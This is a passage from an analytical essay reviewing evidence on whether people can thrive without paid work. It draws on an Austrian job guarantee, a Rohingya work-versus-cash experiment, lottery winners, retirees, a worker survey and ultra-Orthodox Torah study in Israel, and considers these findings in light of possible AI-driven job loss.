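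Kasy and Lehner found no significant effect on anxiety, depression or physical health. They found none on status either, because the late group, who had not started work, already reported higher status than long-term unemployed people in three similar towns nearby. The promise of a job may have been enough to raise their reported status, or perhaps it helped that somebody was taking an interest in them.

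The gains were still present in February 2022, when both groups had been in the programme for at least ten months. Participants scored 0.13 higher than people in the comparison towns on the overall benefits of work, and higher by about the same amount on status. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two groups, because only about 30% of the people approached in the comparison towns answered, against 77% in Gramatneusiedl. The surveys also stopped two years before the programme ended, so they don't show what happened to people's wellbeing after the jobs were gone.

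### What a job guarantee buys

According to official employment records, participants spent 771 days in employment over the whole three and a half years, against 216 for similar people in the comparison towns. Kasy and Lehner point to a 17% rise in unsubsidised employment, but that amounts to 29 days. About 93% of the extra days were in subsidised jobs, so the programme worked mainly by employing people rather than by getting them hired elsewhere.

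Critics worry that guaranteed jobs destroy ordinary ones, for instance if a subsidised gardener takes work from a self-employed one. To test this, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns whose unemployment had followed the same path for a decade. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to this average, more than in any of the 25 comparison towns, and short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. It is therefore unlikely that every guaranteed job displaced an ordinary one, but the data are too noisy to rule out that a few did. Residents also left unemployment faster than people elsewhere even before they reached the nine-month threshold, which is evidence against the worry that people stop looking for work once they know a job is coming.

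Estimates of the cost have become less favourable over time. A briefing from INET Oxford, a research institute, forecast a cost of €29,841 per person a year, just under the roughly €30,000 that unemployment benefits would cost, and described the net cost as zero. Kasy and Lehner's 2025 paper put the extra cost up to the end of 2022 at €388 per participant a month and the extra income at €390. The version accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at €237 and the extra income at only €102. On these figures, participants gained about 43 cents for each extra euro the state spent. The other 57 cents have to be justified by the gains in wellbeing or by the value of the childcare and gardening to the town.

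A larger Austrian programme did more to get people into regular work. In *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme that paid the full cost of employing long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over for up to two years. They compared people on either side of the age limit and found that, two years after the scheme ended, participation had raised regular, unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points. They found no sign that participants had displaced other workers, and no measurable short-run effect on health.

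Kasy and Lehner also think a job guarantee gives workers bargaining power. In *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief on job guarantees and basic income, they argue that no private employer can offer worse conditions than the guaranteed job, since workers would leave. A basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would have the same effect, and either policy would help the cook with the rude customer. Kasy and Lehner see the two as complements, because cash gives people security and control over their lives, while a guaranteed job suits those who have been out of work for a long time and lack company, routine and recognition.

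This seems sensible for today's economy, but it is less clear that a job guarantee would have the same effect after AI. The scheme for older workers succeeded because firms in other industries wanted to hire them, which might no longer be true. The social enterprise in Gramatneusiedl is a better model, because it looked for things the town could use. But a man who restores a chair there knows that it would otherwise have stayed broken. If a machine could restore it in an hour for almost nothing, his job would exist only for his own benefit and he would probably know it, a position no participant in either programme was in.

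### Work or the same money

To separate the effect of work from the effect of pay, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) with Rohingya refugees, whom Myanmar's army had driven into Bangladesh in 2017. The refugees had no legal right to work. Only 11% of those in the study had worked in the previous month, and 78% counted as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

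The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45, about 30% of them women, from 149 blocks of the camps. They assigned whole blocks at random, so that neighbours in the study received the same treatment. For eight weeks, people in 83 blocks had a job, those in 33 blocks received cash, and those in the other 33 were a control group.

The job was to record what fifteen neighbours were doing at four points in the day, by marking a sheet that showed people napping, eating or sitting at a tea stall. Workers did not need to be able to read. They were told that aid organisations would use the data to improve services. The work took about two and a half hours a day, on average three days a week, and paid 150 taka a day, or about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group received 50 taka for the same survey. In the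 camps, where average savings were 195 taka, 450 taka was a large sum.

Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 relative to the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between work and cash was highly statistically significant. Depression alone fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, compared with 0.15 among Rohingya mothers in a year-long programme of weekly counselling. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where it is hard to fake a better result to please an interviewer.

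The cash raised life satisfaction significantly, as the job did, but most of the other gains came only with the work. This fits Stevenson's evidence that income matters more for life satisfaction than for a sense of meaning. It is also a problem for a strong version of Fryer's argument, because very poor people received a large amount of money and most of their distress remained. Fryer could fairly answer that eight weeks of cash does not end insecurity and that the refugees still could not plan their future, but the jobs also lasted only eight weeks.

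The jobs took only about seven and a half hours a week, half of what Keynes guessed people would need to be content. Doing the work, and not just having a job, also seems to have mattered. In the weekly surveys, workers' wellbeing was 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since they had last worked. Yet some benefits, including lower stress, remained six weeks after the jobs had ended.

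### Working for nothing

After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. They then offered those who said they would work for nothing up to 200 taka to answer a short survey instead of working. The answers are the most quoted part of the study, but the percentages need careful reading because they are calculated from different groups.

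In the paper's detailed results, 97% of the workers wanted the extra week, and 73% of these, or about 70% of all workers, would do it unpaid. Of the people who were then given the alternative, 78% turned down the 200 taka and still chose unpaid work, which is about 55% of all workers. The figures in the paper's introduction are nearly the same. There, 69% would work unpaid and 77% of those turned down the money, which comes to 53% of all workers.

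In the abstract of their published article, Hussam and colleagues give a different figure, reporting that 66% of the employed would forgo cash payments to go on working for free. The same figure appeared in their 2021 version, and the published text does not explain it. The detailed results support a figure of about 55% if forgoing cash means turning down the 200 taka, and about 70% if it means only giving up the wage. Either way, most of these very poor people chose to work without pay, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra week turned up and did the work.

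They might have hoped the charity would hire them again. Hussam and colleagues had told them there would be no more work, and also gave a random half of participants a certificate to show future employers, which made no difference to wellbeing. Six weeks later, the former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or to expect one. Some may still have hoped to be rehired. One unpaid week after eight paid ones is also weak evidence of whether people would work unpaid for years.

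### Being worth something to one's family

The mechanism, a greater sense of one's value to the family, is surprising given Jahoda's list. Hussam and colleagues asked people to give a 10 to the person who brought the most value to their family, and to rank themselves on the same scale. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who received cash. Workers also ranked themselves slightly higher when asked about their value to the community, but that difference largely disappeared after accounting for their rank in the family.

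Other features of the job, such as company, time structure and service to the community, seem to explain little of the benefit. Workers had about half a conversation more a day than the cash group, a difference that could be due to chance, and the extra conversations fell on days when they were not working. The two groups spent their time and money in much the same ways. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts so that they could plan ahead had no effect. People who had been idler before the study did not gain more from the job. However, the researchers warn that they did not vary most of these features at random and cannot rule any of them out.

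The gain in family rank came almost entirely from men. Men ranked themselves higher when they had a job and lower when they received cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Men in this community are expected to be the breadwinners, so a man may feel that unearned money exposes his failure to provide, even when it buys the same food. Hussam and colleagues had tried to reduce this feeling by presenting the cash as payment for the surveys.

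Gramatneusiedl, a very different place, offers some support for this, since recognition was also the latent benefit that rose most clearly there. Of the benefits on Jahoda's list, people may miss respect more than a daily timetable. If so, hobbies and clubs that fill the day and provide company would lack the most important benefit unless they also gave people some standing among those close to them.

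### When no family needs a wage

Part of this benefit would probably disappear if every household had a comfortable income from AI. In the camps, 450 taka could double what a refugee consumed in a week, so a man who brought it home was useful to his family. If the state paid each household £60,000 a year, another £20 from a man's part-time job would make very little difference, and his wife and children would know that.

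The money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the men in the cash group brought home just as much and felt less valuable. They had not earned it. This matters partly because men are expected to work, and that norm may weaken when hardly anyone earns. The German pensioners felt better once nobody expected them to look for a job, and men in a society without breadwinners might feel no shame about a payment that everyone receives. People would then lose both the pride of earning and the shame of not earning, and the camp experiment cannot show which loss would be larger.

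Families also need more from their members than wages. The women of Marienthal still had households that depended on them, and they kept more of a routine than their husbands did. A grandfather who collects the children from school is useful even if nobody pays him. This kind of need seems more likely to survive than the need for a wage, though machines may take over much of the housework and some of the care. A single man with no children has fewer people who could need him, and a job may now be his main way of being useful.

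Refugees are a poor model for people with money and freedom. The camps offered little to do, and the people in them had survived ethnic cleansing and could not legally leave to find work. Someone in Vienna with a free afternoon can join a choir or take a train to the mountains, so a small job would probably add less to her life. The job was also light, part-time and for a kind employer. Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against assuming the effect would be the same size in other places or kinds of work. The study does show that money and work are not interchangeable for everyone, even among people who badly need the money.

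## Lottery winners, retirees and what workers say they would do

Unlike the refugees, lottery winners don't badly need money and have plenty of other ways to spend their time. Their wins are also a clearer test of why people work than a century of economic growth, because a prize makes people richer without raising the pay they lose by taking an hour off. Winners who keep working either want more money or get something else from the job.

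### Winners who stay at work

Most lottery winners keep working. For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao wrote to people who had won state lotteries in Ohio and Iowa between 1985 and 1999. Of the 117 people in the final sample, 100 (85.5%) had kept working, although the average prize was $3.63 million in 1999 dollars, or about $7.2 million today. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million called the prize "just a bonus". About 63% of the winners stayed full-time with the same employer, 14% worked part-time and 10% started a business.

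Swedish winners behaved similarly, though their prizes were smaller, averaging just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars. In *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, Furaker and Hedenus (2009) found that fewer than 12% had quit. About 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave, often for a few weeks at a time, 16% had cut their hours, and 62% had made none of these changes. Chan and colleagues report that 85–89% of winners kept working across the American and Swedish studies they reviewed.

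That range is uncertain, partly because only 16% of the Americans who received the questionnaire returned it. Bigger prizes also led more people to quit, though estimates of how many vary widely. Those who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for the 17 who quit. Arvey and colleagues also cite an early study by H. Roy Kaplan in which nearly 80% of million-dollar winners quit their jobs, compared with about 25% of those who won $50,000. In Kaplan's later, larger survey, only about a quarter of million-dollar winners quit.

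People who said that work was central to their lives were less likely to quit, and the gap was wider among those who had won large prizes. It makes sense that attitudes matter most when people no longer need the pay. However, the researchers asked about attitudes after the win, sometimes more than ten years later, and people who had quit may have decided since then that work was never very important to them.

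### Buying time off

Most of what winners do with the money doesn't show up in a count of who quits. The best evidence on hours and earnings comes from Sweden. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) used lotteries in which the researchers could tell exactly what chance had decided. In one, people with a winning scratch card went on a morning television show and drew a second ticket, worth between 50,000 and 5 million kronor. Among guests who drew from the same set of tickets, the size of the prize depended only on luck.

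A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, reduced the winner's earnings by roughly 80,000 kronor over the next ten years, or about half of one year's average income, mostly because winners worked shorter hours. The reduction began at once, lasted more than ten years, and was similar for men and women and for younger and older winners. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that winners earn about 11 öre less over their lifetimes for each krona they win. Dutch winners also reduced their hours but seldom left the labour force, according to *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (2015).

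American winners cut back on work much more than European winners. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare 90,731 working-age people who had won at least $30,000 with people who would win later. Winners' wages fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11%. The average prize was worth roughly $8,000 a year after tax if spread over the rest of the winner's life. For each extra dollar of this income, a household earned about 50 cents less and paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so it had 60 cents more to spend. Golosov and colleagues find smaller effects in Europe even when they measure them the same way, and they warn against applying one country's results to another.

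For every $100 of extra wealth, households in the top quarter of incomes reduced their yearly earnings by $3.10, compared with $1.30 for those in the bottom quarter. Part of this gap exists because a surgeon loses more pay than a cleaner by taking an hour off. Still, it suggests that people in dull, badly paid jobs are not the only ones who would like to work less.

This evidence suggests that most people want to work less, but not to stop working. That is closer to Keynes's short week than to a life of leisure, although an 11% cut would take only four or five hours off a 40-hour week.

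Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players and found that large wins also brought lasting gains in life satisfaction. The gain in happiness was much less clear, and Stockholm University's headline, *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, refers only to contentment. Unemployment similarly affects how people judge their lives more than it affects their daily mood.

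### Chosen and forced retirement

Retirees are a much larger group than lottery winners, and most of them do stop working. According to Chan and colleagues, over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study they cite followed people through retirement and found that about 70% showed little change in wellbeing, while about 25% dipped and then recovered. The remaining 5%, who were often leaving stressful or unhappy jobs, improved steadily. No group declined permanently, but the study covered only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which leaves out many whose health failed.

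About 20–30% of retirees say that illness, a layoff or the need to care for somebody forced them to retire. They have worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers account for earlier health, income and type of job, and their decline resembles that of the unemployed. Chan and colleagues offer no evidence that these retirees are the same people as the 25% who dipped and recovered, although the proportions are similar.

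In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worse than any other group of mothers, including those who went out to work because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the value of choice itself, because people tend to choose retirement when they have something to retire to. A man who leaves his job to sail already has a boat and friends at the harbour. Statistical controls for income don't capture these advantages, and giving everyone a choice would not provide them.

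Retirement also seems to harm the mind. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement policies, which affect when people stop working but have no obvious direct effect on memory. They found that early retirement led to significant drops in cognitive ability, and later studies confirmed this for the United States and Britain. The decline is worse for men. If people lose the abilities they stop using, an activity as demanding as a job might protect them equally well, but the decline suggests that many retirees do not find one.

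Retirement has a smaller effect on people's sense of purpose, and the effect varies with the job. Their sense of purpose falls slightly on average, but it often rises among those who leave low-status or physically demanding jobs that gave them little control.

### An hour or two a week

Some retirees volunteer in place of their old jobs. Chan and colleagues report that among older people, volunteering for just one hour a week is associated with better life satisfaction, sense of purpose and health, and that volunteering for more than two hours adds little. Those who do several kinds of volunteering benefit more, as do those who feel appreciated. In the camp experiment, a job of seven and a half hours a week was also enough to help, and the workers' sense of their value to their families seemed to matter most.

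Healthy and cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may explain only part of their well-being. Two hours a week also leaves a great deal of time to fill. A retired teacher who helps at a food bank on Tuesdays usually also has a house, old friends and a pension from a long career.

Caring for family helps less reliably. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, but those who raise their grandchildren are often under strain, especially grandfathers.

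### When nobody expects a person to work

Nobody thinks pensioners ought to have a job, which also sets them apart from the unemployed. The German study mentioned earlier, by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, comes close to isolating this difference. The unemployed people in it became more satisfied once they counted as pensioners, though little else in their lives had changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age, although they neither received significantly more from the government nor took part in more social activities.

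The change of label may be only part of the explanation. A pensioner can also stop applying for jobs and getting rejected, and he knows that his pension will arrive next year. The result could therefore partly support Fryer's view that poverty and uncertainty cause most of the harm in unemployment. Both explanations are encouraging for a future without work, because a secure payment to everyone would end the job search as well as the stigma.

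Other evidence supports the role of norms more directly. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. Men generally suffer more than women from losing a job. In Germany, living with a partner makes unemployment harder for men and easier for women, as one would expect where people still see the man as the breadwinner.

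The British study mentioned earlier, by the economist Andrew Clark, found that unemployment hurt less when a partner or others nearby were also out of work, which suggests that people take their norm from those around them. The unemployment of others could make people who still had jobs feel worse. They may have feared for their own jobs, felt guilty, or stayed in a job they disliked because there was nowhere else to go.

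If nobody worked, much of what makes unemployment painful today could disappear, along with the fear of losing a job, but this goes far beyond the evidence. Even in the British regions with the most unemployment, most people who wanted a job had one. The study therefore compares places with somewhat more or less unemployment, and is weak evidence about a place where everybody is out of work. The findings also concern the stigma of joblessness, which people could lose without regaining any economic purpose.

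### What workers would take to quit

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) put the question to people who still have jobs, surveying 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The Indian respondents answered online and 77% were graduates, so they do not represent Indian workers. Across the four countries, 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs.

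Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, with their pension and other benefits preserved. If they refused, he offered 70%, and so on up to 120%. A slight majority said they would quit for 80%, and about three quarters for 100%. One in five said they would keep working even if offered 120%, and this share was nearly the same among low and high earners.

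He also sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. Those he calls intrinsic put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, and those he calls transactional put pay and benefits first. The rest put companionship at work or social status first.

| Main motive | Share of workers | Median income to quit, % of salary | Would stay even at 120% | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
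|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

The last two columns come from a separate question about what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. Respondents could choose several activities. Most transactional workers (79%) said they would spend time on leisure, but a large minority would also look for work or start a business. Status-driven workers ask for the least money to leave, which is surprising if their jobs give them status. Jacobs suggests they would use the income to look for something more prestigious.

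Pay is the main motive for 38% of American workers and 32% of British ones, but for only 19% of Danes. Jacobs links this difference to Denmark's stronger safety net, which is plausible, though four countries are too few to show it.

Jacobs's finding that three quarters of workers care most about something other than money also depends on how he broke ties. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to more than one motive, and he assigned each of them to the tied motive that fewer workers rated that highly. Because top scores are most common for pay and benefits, a nurse who calls both her salary and her sense of purpose "very important" counts as intrinsically motivated. We can't tell from these scores which she would choose if she had to give one up.

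### What the price implies

Jacobs's model gives another way to read the answers. In words, the income that would just persuade someone to quit is

*salary + the money value of the job's other benefits − the money value of what life outside the job would offer instead.*

If the nurse earns £40,000 a year and would leave for £32,000, then by this formula she values life outside the job £8,000 a year more than the companionship, purpose and status she gets at work. About three quarters of workers would leave for their full salary or less, so they value these benefits no more than what they expect to find outside work, while the remaining quarter value them more.

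Jacobs concludes that income payments may be necessary but are unlikely to be enough, because they cannot replace what people value in work besides pay. His figures support this for only a minority of workers. Most said that full pay without the job would be a fair exchange, and many would accept less. His comparison between motives is better supported, but the difference is modest. Intrinsic workers want about five percentage points more of their salary than transactional ones, after adjustments that include the people who refused every offer.

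They could be wrong about themselves, because people may not notice the latent benefits of a job until they lose them. The offers were also generous. Jacobs offered at least 60% of salary, while the American basic income proposals that Golosov and colleagues list would pay $6,000 to $12,000 a year, or 10–20% of a typical full-time salary of $60,000.

### Why winners stay when workers say they would leave

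Three quarters of workers say they would quit if they could keep their current salary, yet only about one in seven of the American lottery winners quit after winning millions. Surveys can mislead, but most of the gap probably arises because lottery winners lose their salary when they quit, while the surveyed workers would keep theirs.

Lottery winners keep their prize if they stay at work, but workers in Jacobs's survey would get the guaranteed income only if they quit. A worker who earns £30,000 and turns down the same amount to quit is in effect working for nothing. The survey is therefore closer to a future in which a job adds nothing to a person's income, while the lottery is closer to a basic income, which people would keep whether or not they worked.

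Strikingly, a quarter of workers would not quit even if guaranteed their full salary. Some may have distrusted the guarantee or expected a pay rise. Jacobs checked the second possibility and found that workers under 30, who should have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least to quit. More than half of the Rohingya refugees chose a week of unpaid work over a payment, but they were giving up only one small payment and had far less to do with a free week than these workers would.

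People's plans for their free time deserve more skepticism. Many say they would start a business, and some of the winners in Ohio and Iowa did. But in the Swedish lotteries, where the random draw provides a proper comparison group, winning made people less likely to be self-employed. Jacobs himself warns that survey respondents face no consequences for saying they would quit or stay.

For decades, researchers have also asked people what they would do if they won the lottery. Paulsen's *Economically Forced to Work* reviews 22 such surveys from 1955 to 2005. The usual question lets people say that they would keep working but *in a different job*, and Paulsen argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what the answers show about people's discontent with their current jobs. If people who choose that answer are counted only as willing to keep working, the results hide their wish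 to change jobs.

### Political reactions

Jacobs also wanted to explain why workers displaced by earlier technologies often turned to right-wing populist parties, even where the state gave them financial support. Perhaps the money did not make up for the status and meaning they had lost. If so, people who value their work for reasons besides pay should react more strongly when AI threatens it.

His first results mostly suggest the opposite. Transactional workers were the most pessimistic about how AI would affect their country's politics. In all four groups, people who expected AI to replace them were slightly less pessimistic about this than those who felt their jobs were safe. The groups hardly differed in their intention to vote for a right-wing or populist party, and people who expected to lose their jobs to AI were not clearly more likely to intend to vote for one.

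Jacobs found the pattern he predicted when he looked at whether people expected AI to harm jobs across their industry. Among those who expected severe harm, pessimism about politics was 0.98 standard deviations above average for intrinsic workers and 0.84 for transactional ones. That difference is small, and it comes from a second measure that Jacobs tried after the first did not show the effect. People who are generally pessimistic may also have answered both questions pessimistically. Jacobs does not claim to have shown cause and effect, and the survey is weak evidence that losing meaningful work would turn people against democratic institutions.

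### The Google DeepMind review

Chan and colleagues conclude from evidence on unemployment, retirement and lottery wins that people can live well without paid work. They say that how people fare depends mainly on whether they chose to stop, whether they get work's latent benefits elsewhere, and how their society treats people without jobs. They recommend offering a range of options, including volunteering, civic roles and publicly provided jobs, because people miss different things about work.

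The review calls payments such as a basic income "valuable but highly insufficient". The payments would not replace the latent benefits of work or change the norm that people should work, and they could leave people dependent on whoever pays. To illustrate the danger of dependence, the review cites evidence that women with their own income find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%.

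The worry about dependence is reasonable, but it applies just as much to publicly provided jobs, as the authors recognise in the case of Gulf citizens. Their conclusion about basic income is stronger than their evidence supports. They left out the basic income trials, the most direct evidence about the policy, partly because most participants had jobs. Some of the evidence they did include supports giving people money. In American states with more generous unemployment benefits, for example, unemployment raised the risk of suicide less.

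The review's four authors all work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies building the technology that might displace workers. Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford, the company supported his survey, and he commented on the review, so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other. Both state that they do not represent the company's views. It is hard to say which way a conflict of interest would bias them. An AI company might welcome the conclusion that people can thrive without jobs, but also the conclusion that large cash payments, which AI companies could end up funding through taxes, are not the answer.

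### Leaving work where others still honour it

Chan and colleagues admit that their evidence comes from societies with a strong norm to work, and that future societies may differ greatly. Lottery winners could keep their jobs because employers still wanted them. If AI did the work, the bus driver with $20 million might have no job, and the quarter of workers who would turn down full pay to leave their jobs would have to leave anyway. These people might then resemble those forced into retirement more than the contented majority who chose it.

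The lesson about choice is also hard to apply. A government could let people choose between volunteering, study and a public job, but it could not offer them necessary work if none were left.

The comparison with retirees is the most reassuring one, but it depends heavily on the norm to work. Many people regard a pension as something earned. The Germans who felt better at pension age were still subject to the norm, which exempts people old enough to have done their share. A retired nurse who spends her days in the garden can tell a stranger that she worked on the wards for forty years, but a woman of twenty living on an AI dividend could not say anything like that. She might not need to if nobody else her age could either, but we can't learn from studies of pensioners whether she would feel free or useless.

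## Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel: standing earned through study

A young ultra-Orthodox man in Israel who has never had a job can say that he studies when asked what he does, and his community respects that answer. The ultra-Orthodox, or Haredim, are strictly observant Jews who make up about 14% of Israel's population. Many of the men spend much of their adult life studying the Torah, which here means the Hebrew Bible and the rabbinic law and commentary that grew from it.

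In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called this perhaps "the most successful experiment so far" in living contentedly without work, according to The Algemeiner's *Yuval Harari and Religion* (2018). Other articles on automation took up the example, including The Jewish Chronicle's *What Charedim can teach us in a world of robots* (2018). It is a good example, but Harari got some of the facts wrong.

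### How study earns respect

Young men study at a yeshiva, a religious academy, from about age 17. After marriage, many move to a kollel, where married men study full time. The traditional day has morning, afternoon and evening sessions, and students spend much of it in pairs, arguing over a page of the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts the number of yeshiva and kollel students at 169,366 in 2023, 83% more than ten years earlier.

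Yeshiva life offers all five of the latent benefits that Jahoda thought only employment could provide for so many people. It is a good counterexample to her claim, although yeshivas have their own pressures that keep people coming.

When considering a match, families treat a young man's level of study as a sign of how serious he is and how good a husband he would make. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *From the Yeshiva World to the Practical World*, outstanding students can expect a desirable religious job, a good match or generous help from the bride's parents towards a flat, so standing that doesn't come from a man's pay can still bring him money.

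Few students can be outstanding. The same study, based on a survey of 530 students and interviews with rabbis and teachers, describes young men who can't cope with whole days of study or don't want them. Unlike workers who are bad at one trade and can try another, they stay because their community accepts no other path. About 18% of students aged 17 to 23 attend what the study calls "soft yeshivot", which put less academic pressure on them.

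Israelis disagree about whether these men have an economic purpose. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews believe that study protects the Jewish people, so they see a man who studies as doing something others need, and his wife and her parents are often willing to pay for it. Many other Israelis don't want what he produces. AI would not easily take this purpose away. Even if a machine could answer any question about the Talmud, it could not fulfill his religious duty to study it.

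### Who pays

Wives pay for much of the men's study. Cahaner and Malach report that 81% of ultra-Orthodox women have jobs, about the same as other Jewish women, compared with 54% of ultra-Orthodox men. Many households live on one wage, almost always the woman's, and ultra-Orthodox women have 6.5 children on average. In 2022 the average ultra-Orthodox household earned 14,816 shekels a month before tax, compared with 24,466 for other Jewish households.

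The state supports students and collects little from their families. Ultra-Orthodox households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. They also help one another. About 89% of adults give money to the community, compared with 61% of other Jews, and a family that runs short can borrow from a *gemach*, an interest-free loan fund.

Men's decisions to study depend partly on money. About a third of ultra-Orthodox men had jobs in 2002, but 52% did by 2015, after governments had encouraged them to work and families had come to need the income. The rise then stopped, probably because the state had increased its support for students, according to Cahaner and Malach. Israel Democracy Institute figures show that employment fell from 55.5% in 2023 to 54% in 2024. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) also reports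 a moderate decline since 2023, especially among young men.

*Between Torah Learning and Wage Earning* (Gonen, 2006) found that about two thirds of ultra-Orthodox men in Stamford Hill, London, earned a living while still studying to some degree. In Israel in the early 1990s, about two thirds of ultra-Orthodox men did not work. Britain has no conscription, whereas Israel let men defer military service for as long as study was their main occupation, but barred them from paid work during the deferment. Gonen calls this a trap, because many of them would otherwise have considered taking a job.

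The draft may not explain the whole difference, because Stamford Hill is mostly Hasidic and work patterns differ between branches of ultra-Orthodoxy. Still, a shared religion doesn't lead to full-time study by itself. In Israel, only a few hundred men once studied full-time, and draft deferment and public money helped make it the norm.

### What Harari got wrong

About half of ultra-Orthodox men had no job at any given time. Harari wrote that about half "never work", but that share must be smaller, because some men without a job at the time of a survey work later. For example, a man who studies until he is 35 and then teaches for thirty years is jobless in one survey and employed in a later one. We can't calculate the share who never work from employment rates alone.

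"Post-work" is also an odd description of this community, since about two thirds of its working-age adults have jobs, averaging men and women, and the men who study live on other people's work.

Harari also said that these men have higher life satisfaction than any other group in Israel. The surveys do find the highest satisfaction among the ultra-Orthodox, but they cover all ultra-Orthodox adults, not just these men. The wellbeing figures below come from a 2021 survey by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, reported in the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2022* (Malach and Cahaner, 2022). The figures for poverty (2023) and food insecurity (2024) come from the 2025 edition.

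| Measure | Ultra-Orthodox | Other Jews |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of life satisfaction | 61% | 24% |
| Emotional state "very good" | 82% | 58% |
| Feel lonely at least sometimes | 18% | 32% |
| Feel depressed at least sometimes | 29% | 45% |
| Have difficulty covering household expenses | 47% | 36% |
| Families in poverty | 33% | 14% |
| Households with food insecurity | 25% | 19% |

Men without jobs are a little under a quarter of working-age adults in the community, so the 61% would be possible even if none of them had chosen the top answer. That is very unlikely, but the figures can't show whether full-time students are happier than ultra-Orthodox men with jobs, which is the comparison that matters here.

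The size of the gap also depends on which answers count as satisfied. BloombergQuint's *In a Post-Work World, Israel’s Ultra-Orthodox Point the Way* cites a government survey in which 98% of the ultra-Orthodox were satisfied with their lives. But 92% of all Israeli Jews said the same in 2024, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *91% of Israelis are satisfied with their lives, survey shows* (2025). The ultra-Orthodox differ mainly in how many choose the very top of the scale.

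### Religion, children and those who leave

Much of this satisfaction may have nothing to do with how the men spend their days. *Happiness and Financial Satisfaction in Israel* (Van Praag, Romanov and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2010) analysed a 2006 national survey and found that religiosity had a significant effect on happiness. Among Jews, having children also did more for the wellbeing of religious people than of secular people. A devout community with large families might therefore report high satisfaction whether its men studied or worked.

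Cheerful people might also be more drawn to religion. Van Praag and colleagues point out that most people take their level of religiosity from their parents, which makes this less likely, but they still consider the direction of causation unclear.

Religious belief is probably not enough to make people satisfied without the community around it. The Jewish Press (2015) reports that the Taub Center, an Israeli policy institute, found that satisfaction rose with religiosity among Jews but not among other Israelis. Nearly 38% of religious non-Jews felt lonely, a higher share than among less religious non-Jews. This is only weak evidence, because Israel's Arab citizens differ from the ultra-Orthodox in many other ways.

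Unhappy people may leave the ultra-Orthodox community, and surveys then count them as other Jews. This could inflate the ultra-Orthodox figures, but probably not by enough to explain them. Suppose one in seven people raised ultra-Orthodox had left, and none of them would have chosen the top answer if they had stayed. The 61% would fall to about 52%, still more than twice the figure for other Jews.

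Ultra-Orthodox Jews may also answer survey questions differently. ch10.co.il's *Who is happier* describes a study that considered gratitude and optimism as explanations for part of the difference in happiness, and people whose religion teaches them to be thankful may choose the top answer more readily. They don't rate everything highly, though. Only about a quarter are satisfied with their economic situation, the same share as among other Jews, although even that may be high for people with so much less money.

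### The cost of leaving

Boys commit to this life long before they can judge it. Only 16% of ultra-Orthodox boys take any school-leaving exams, compared with 86% of pupils in the state and state-religious schools and 77% of ultra-Orthodox girls. A man who decides at 25 that he would rather be an engineer has to start with school mathematics. Ultra-Orthodox employees earn 56% of what other Jewish workers earn, partly because they have little training.

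He may also lose the approval of the people he knows best. *Hope and Resilience During a Pandemic Among Three Cultural Groups in Israel* describes families and communities that give unusually strong support but also demand accepted behaviour. *Enlisting in the army in the Jewish Ultraorthodox community* found that the community's attitude threatened the wellbeing of young men who broke the norm by becoming soldiers. Those who still felt part of the community fared better.

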